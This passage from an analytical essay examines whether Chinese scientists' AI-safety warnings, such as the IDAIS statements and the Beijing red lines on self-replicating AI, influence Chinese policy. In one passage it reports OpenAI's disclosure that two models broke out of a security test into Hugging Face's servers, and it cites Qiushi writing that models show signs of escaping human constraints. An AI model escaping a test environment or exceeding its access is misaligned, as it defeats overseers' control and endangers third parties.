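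The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, was mainly about the use of AI by criminals and terrorists. In the statement, which Tsinghua AIR published in both languages, the signatories predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would get "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year. They wanted dangerous levels of cyber capability to trigger tests and delayed release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

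The London statement doesn't use the term "red line", but two of the Beijing lines address risks it discusses. The Beijing line on cyberattacks covers systems that carry them out autonomously, so it may not cover attacks in which a criminal picks the target, starts the attack and lets AI do most of the work. Such attacks were much of what worried the London signatories. On biology, the signatories wrote that frontier systems outperform PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to pathogen design. That is close to what the Beijing line on weapons forbids, but they did not discuss whether any system had crossed it, and it is unclear who would announce a crossing if the people who drew the lines don't.

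It helps to check the statement in both languages because the figures differ. The English version has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

### Statements that bind nobody

IDAIS statements do not bind any government or company. Concordia's writers acknowledged this about Zhipu and ByteDance in 2024, but they still wrote of a "consensus among leading Chinese and Western scientists". The consensus is among those who chose to attend, many of whom attend every time. A scientist who thinks extinction from AI is a fantasy has little reason to spend several days drafting a statement about how to prevent it. Yao has signed all five statements, but his fifth signature is almost no evidence of how many other Chinese scientists agree with him.

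China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) raises another concern, that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ "in fundamental ways". If so, people could sign the same words and mean different things by them. This is a serious problem for a phrase like "AI safety" but much less of one for the Beijing red lines, because a ban on AI that copies itself without approval means much the same in either language.

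The best argument for the statements is that they give governments agreed wording to start from. Gardels compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957. The conferences couldn't bind anyone either, but Gardels credits them with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their task was easier in one way, because governments owned the nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most frontier AI.

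There is some testimony that the wording has already been useful. After the Venice meeting, Zhang Ya-Qin, a founder of the series, said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference for policies and regulations. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), another of the organisers' announcements, reports his remark but gives no example. The ITU, a UN agency, is a more independent source. Its report, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), cites the Ditchley Park and Beijing statements as examples of unofficial dialogues that have "informed" later official negotiations, which could mean that negotiators copied a clause or only that they read the statements.

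The general idea of red lines has spread. Two months after the Beijing meeting, Tse told the AI summit in Seoul that there was "an urgent need to broker consensus" on them, according to Concordia AI. In September 2025 campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly. It had over 200 signatories at first, according to Jackson (2025) in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, and later more than 300. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi all signed, as did Zhipu, under its new name Z.ai. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, is on the campaign's list of *Individual Signatories*. *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, a French version of the call, urges governments to reach a political agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

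The campaigners did not adopt the five Beijing definitions, leaving definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. They note that top scientists from the United States and China have already asked for specific red lines, presumably in the IDAIS statements. Their own examples include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on using it for mass surveillance, neither of which is on the Beijing list. A longer list attracts more supporters but also gives more governments something to object to. Mass surveillance is a much more awkward subject for Beijing than self-copying AI, even though the campaigners note that all UNESCO member states have nominally accepted a ban.

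Governments also have other priorities. In the consultations before a UN session on AI governance, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In late September 2026, three months before the Global Call's deadline, the two organisations that had led it joined AI Safety Connect in urging governments to open negotiations on international thresholds. That week, more than 27 heads of state and government did state that AI should remain under human control. In October, around 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Two and a half years earlier, the Beijing signatories had asked for international institutions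 with enforcement powers.

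## Whether the experts' warnings reach Chinese policy

The Chinese scientists who signed the Beijing red lines can't make policy, but several advise policymakers. Sheehan argued in August 2024 that concern about AI safety had grown first among elite scientists and was now gaining "some traction in the country's top policy circles". Scientists' concerns could plausibly reach policy this way, because academics fill most of the government's advisory bodies and Chinese business leaders have less say in policy debates than American ones.

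It is hard to tell whether the experts' warnings influence policy, because officials may use the scientists' words for their own reasons. For example, China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but Sheehan points out that it also feared being shut out of international rule-making. A binding rule would be much better evidence than a phrase in a speech, because rules cost companies money and may slow economic growth.

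### From "human control" to named risks

The phrase "human control" is the best example of an expert committee's language becoming Xi Jinping's. In September 2021 the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, which Xue Lan chaired, published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 contained almost the same words, and he used the phrase again in Washington in September 2026. This doesn't prove that the experts influenced policy, because Party leaders had been calling for "controllable" AI for years, and Sheehan thinks they mostly meant control by the Chinese state. Lee likewise questions whose control Xi meant in Washington.

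China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, was more concrete in July 2023, when he told the Security Council that people must be able to press a "stop button" at critical moments. Zeng Yi warned of extinction at the same meeting. Zhang's speech was presumably finished before the meeting, so Zeng's is unlikely to have influenced it. But a stop button is meant for a machine that acts on its own, so Zhang's remark was probably not about censorship.

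In July 2024 the Party's leaders called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" at the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. Sheehan translates the Chinese more literally than this official English version, as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like a plan for a regulator. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so Sheehan infers its meaning from where the clause appears. It comes after food safety, drug safety and biosecurity, in a subsection that also covers disaster relief, while AI-generated content comes up elsewhere. He concludes that the Party meant large-scale threats to public safety.

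This is good evidence against the censorship reading, but it doesn't show that loss of control was meant, because a criminal who used AI to attack a power grid would also be a large-scale threat to public safety. The commentaries that followed didn't settle the matter. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, whereas an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology".

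The governance framework from TC260, the standards committee, is the most specific of these texts. Version 3.0, from September 2026, recognises both loss of control and biological risks from AI. Loss of control was already in the 2024 version, and officials have kept it through two revisions while the government pushed hard for AI-led growth.

### Advisers with a new title

In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the Paris summit, as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called it "a significant victory" for people who had long warned about catastrophic risks.

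They also found that CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it doesn't test models itself, though some of its members do, including Shanghai AI Lab. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development first and describes it as a research network.

Its leaders said that the government supported it, which Singer and colleagues found credible, and a Chinese official confirmed the support in 2025. Other countries had left China out of their network of safety institutes, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presented the new body as a bid for inclusion. Singer and colleagues likewise suspected that the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. If so, the experts got their title because they were useful abroad. The title may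 not give them much more say at home, but it probably gives them some, since officials who need advice on frontier risks now have an obvious group to ask.

At least two scientists have had access to China's top leaders. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, and that July he warned in public about AI that improves itself. His public warning doesn't show what he told the Politburo, and he could have spent the briefing on chips and the training of engineers. Official accounts of these sessions report Xi's remarks and almost nothing of the lecturer's.

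The case of Gao Wen, who had briefed the Politburo before him, is a good reason for caution. In a 2021 paper on machines that improve themselves until they far surpass people, Gao and his co-authors wrote that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". But Gao gave his Politburo lecture in 2018, three years before the paper, and in July 2024 he described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility. Still, the two cases suggest that worrying publicly about such risks doesn't disqualify a scientist from advising China's leaders.

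### What developers have to do

China has binding rules for AI. Its early regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry out "safety/security evaluations", but according to Sheehan the purpose was to stop politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights. Lee finds that politically sensitive content is still a Chinese developer's most immediate regulatory worry, because a violation can put the whole business at risk.

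Chinese companies' commitments on extreme risks are voluntary. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and other firms later joined a domestic pledge. TC260's framework is guidance. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results. None of these arrangements requires a company to hold back a model that fails a test for self-replication or deception.

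Officials may still take the risks seriously. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe a cycle in which Beijing's balance between control and growth shifts with its view of China's economy and technological position. A government that thinks it is behind has a strong reason to put off expensive safety rules, even if it believes the danger is real. Chinese policy advisers have a saying for this, which Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." China already evaluates models for content, so it could add tests for extreme risks to its existing system. So far the experts have influenced official documents much more than the requirements for companies.

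### Other worries come first

Much of the official evidence suggests that extreme risks are not a policy priority. For example, a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority. Analysts who think loss of control is unlikely in the near term may still believe it would be disastrous. But officials with limited money and staff will usually address the highest priorities first.

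In a signed essay in September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out six categories of AI risk, starting with political security. According to Lee's summary, he warned that hostile forces could use faked audio and video for "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership and tighter control of online information. He did not propose slowing AI development.

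A security minister would probably put political security first whatever he thought about superintelligence, so the essay is better evidence of his ministry's priorities than of the whole government's. But Lee's larger point is that this ministry is powerful. People working on frontier risks have some support in the science ministry and at Shanghai AI Lab, but "far less institutional authority" than the security and industrial bureaucracies. The industrial bureaucracies also have numerical targets, since the government wants adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

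Lee admits that the division isn't neat. The internet regulator, which polices online content, is on the control side of the bureaucracy. But it also supervises the committee that wrote the governance framework, the official text that is most explicit about loss of control.

The foreign ministry's reaction to American calls for a slowdown is weaker evidence than it looks. On 14 September 2026, when asked about an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering" would "only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance" (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). But Amodei had also asked for tighter export controls on chips for China and described the Communist Party as the chief authoritarian rival, as Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) point out in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*

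The timing supports their reading. Beijing made no official statement when OpenAI's chief executive, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said in June and July that safety might require slowing down, so the attack on China seems to have provoked the ministry more than the idea of slowing down did. Beijing's silence doesn't imply approval, though, and Sheehan and Zhuang found that Chinese technical and policy circles were "in no way embracing" a slowdown. But some influential people told them in private that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in slowing down as one response. The article doesn't identify these people, so readers can't check the claim.

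### A sentence in *Qiushi*

The most striking evidence on the other side is an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally, published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, which might even threaten human survival.

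*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the term for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) more loosely, as a burst of progress, but the words about human survival are equally strong on either reading.

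The short passage comes after the discussion of faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, though Qing Yuan introduces it as more alarming than these. The proposals are much milder than the warning. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a Qiushi Online article from 27 November that refers readers to the essay, recommends starting international cooperation with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. Xue Lan had argued for nearly the opposite order, with loss of control among the first subjects for common rules. Starting with easy projects may build trust, but it is an odd choice if human survival is at stake.

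The same article calls for safety red lines and permanent human control, and for leaving industry reasonable room to experiment. It omits the essay's passage about human survival. The editors may have cut the essay's account of the risks to save space, but they would probably have kept the passage if it had announced a new policy.

It's also unclear whether Chinese experts were the source of the idea. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan 钟言, 2026), a commentary published on the journal's website in July 2026, discussed loss of control at length after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong wrote that something people had long feared had finally happened. The commentary cites Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and, as the sceptic, Yann LeCun, but doesn't mention Yao,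 Zeng or Xue. The Party's writers may have learned to worry as much from American news and Hinton's visit to Shanghai as from professors at Tsinghua.

Zhong Yan also blamed the incident on America's market-led approach to AI and rejected any halt to development. It is easy for the Party press to write about loss of control when the AI is American. The commentary's long passage about warning systems, safety bottom lines and human control recurs almost word for word in the November article, so the two pieces repeat one official formula and are not separate signs of concern.

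Zeng has had a more direct route through the *People's Daily*, which in January 2026 printed a conversation between him and one of its commentators on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence (Peng and Zeng, 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*). An editor at the Party's main newspaper evidently thought he was suitable to explain the subject to Chinese readers.

### Whether the experts mean it

Logogram gives two reasons to be careful when interpreting public statements in China. First, people with careers to protect generally don't contradict the Party's guidelines, and some prominent figures repeat messages they have been told to promote. Second, scientists may talk about AI safety to join a global class of far-sighted experts, which Logogram finds more likely when a person's interest is recent and shallow.

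The essay convincingly answers the suspicion that the warnings are all a show for foreigners. Most of the remarks Logogram collected were in Chinese, many of them in speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English. A campaign to deceive Americans would surely have included some translations. The scientists could still be seeking status at home, but some have long records on the subject, which makes that less likely. Huang Tiejun's goes back to 2015, when the subject offered little status, and Yao has raised safety in talks since about 2020.

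Logogram also thinks that experts have considerable freedom to speak while the leadership has not settled on a position. The date of a statement therefore affects how much it reveals about the speaker's own views. Before October 2023, a scientist who said that AI must stay under human control was taking a position that Xi had not yet endorsed in his initiative. Saying so has been safe since then, which makes it weaker evidence of what the speaker thinks. Yao's signature on the 2025 call for a pause in developing superintelligence is better evidence, because it went well beyond the official line. By the same reasoning, if Chinese scientists have said little in favour of a slowdown since the foreign ministry's comments in September 2026, that is weak evidence that they oppose one.

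Experts can be sincerely worried about AI risk without having a good plan to address it. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, says that safety should advance as fast as capability. Logogram's essay rates his lab's testing for dangerous capabilities among the best such work in China, but gives less credit to SafeWork-R1, the lab's supposedly safe-by-design model, whose training looks much like that of other models. It also describes the 2021 paper that Huang wrote with Gao Wen as rambling and sometimes confused.

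Even if the experts' warnings are sincere, their views may be unusual in China. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that warnings of doom feel remote and Western to many people there, and CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Other experts, quoted in Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the nationalist, state-run *Global Times*, thought that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China.

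### How foreign readers use the warnings

Foreign interest in these statements comes largely from an argument that Thompson often hears in the United States (*How China Thinks About AI*, 2026). The argument is that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does too, and China won't. Anyone who wants a slowdown has to dispute the claim that China won't join one, and quoting Chinese scientists is an obvious way to do that.

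MIRI, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, used them in this way in its July 2026 memo. Its quotations from Zeng and Yao show that eminent people in China fear losing control of AI. But MIRI needs the Chinese government to agree to a halt, and scientists' fear doesn't show that it would.

China remained open to some cooperation on safety after the foreign ministry's "fearmongering" remark, although Sheehan and Zhuang report that some commentators argued it had rejected all cooperation. Within two weeks of the remark, Xi and Trump had agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents. After the two leaders met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", though China's record of the meeting gives little detail.

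Foreign attention may make it harder for the experts to influence policy. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese policymakers must see AI safety as a domestic priority, not a foreign demand, and compares it with climate change, which they came to take seriously in the late 2000s. If American campaigners quote a Chinese scientist as an ally, that scientist could find it harder to persuade officials in Beijing who already suspect that a slowdown is a way to hold China back.
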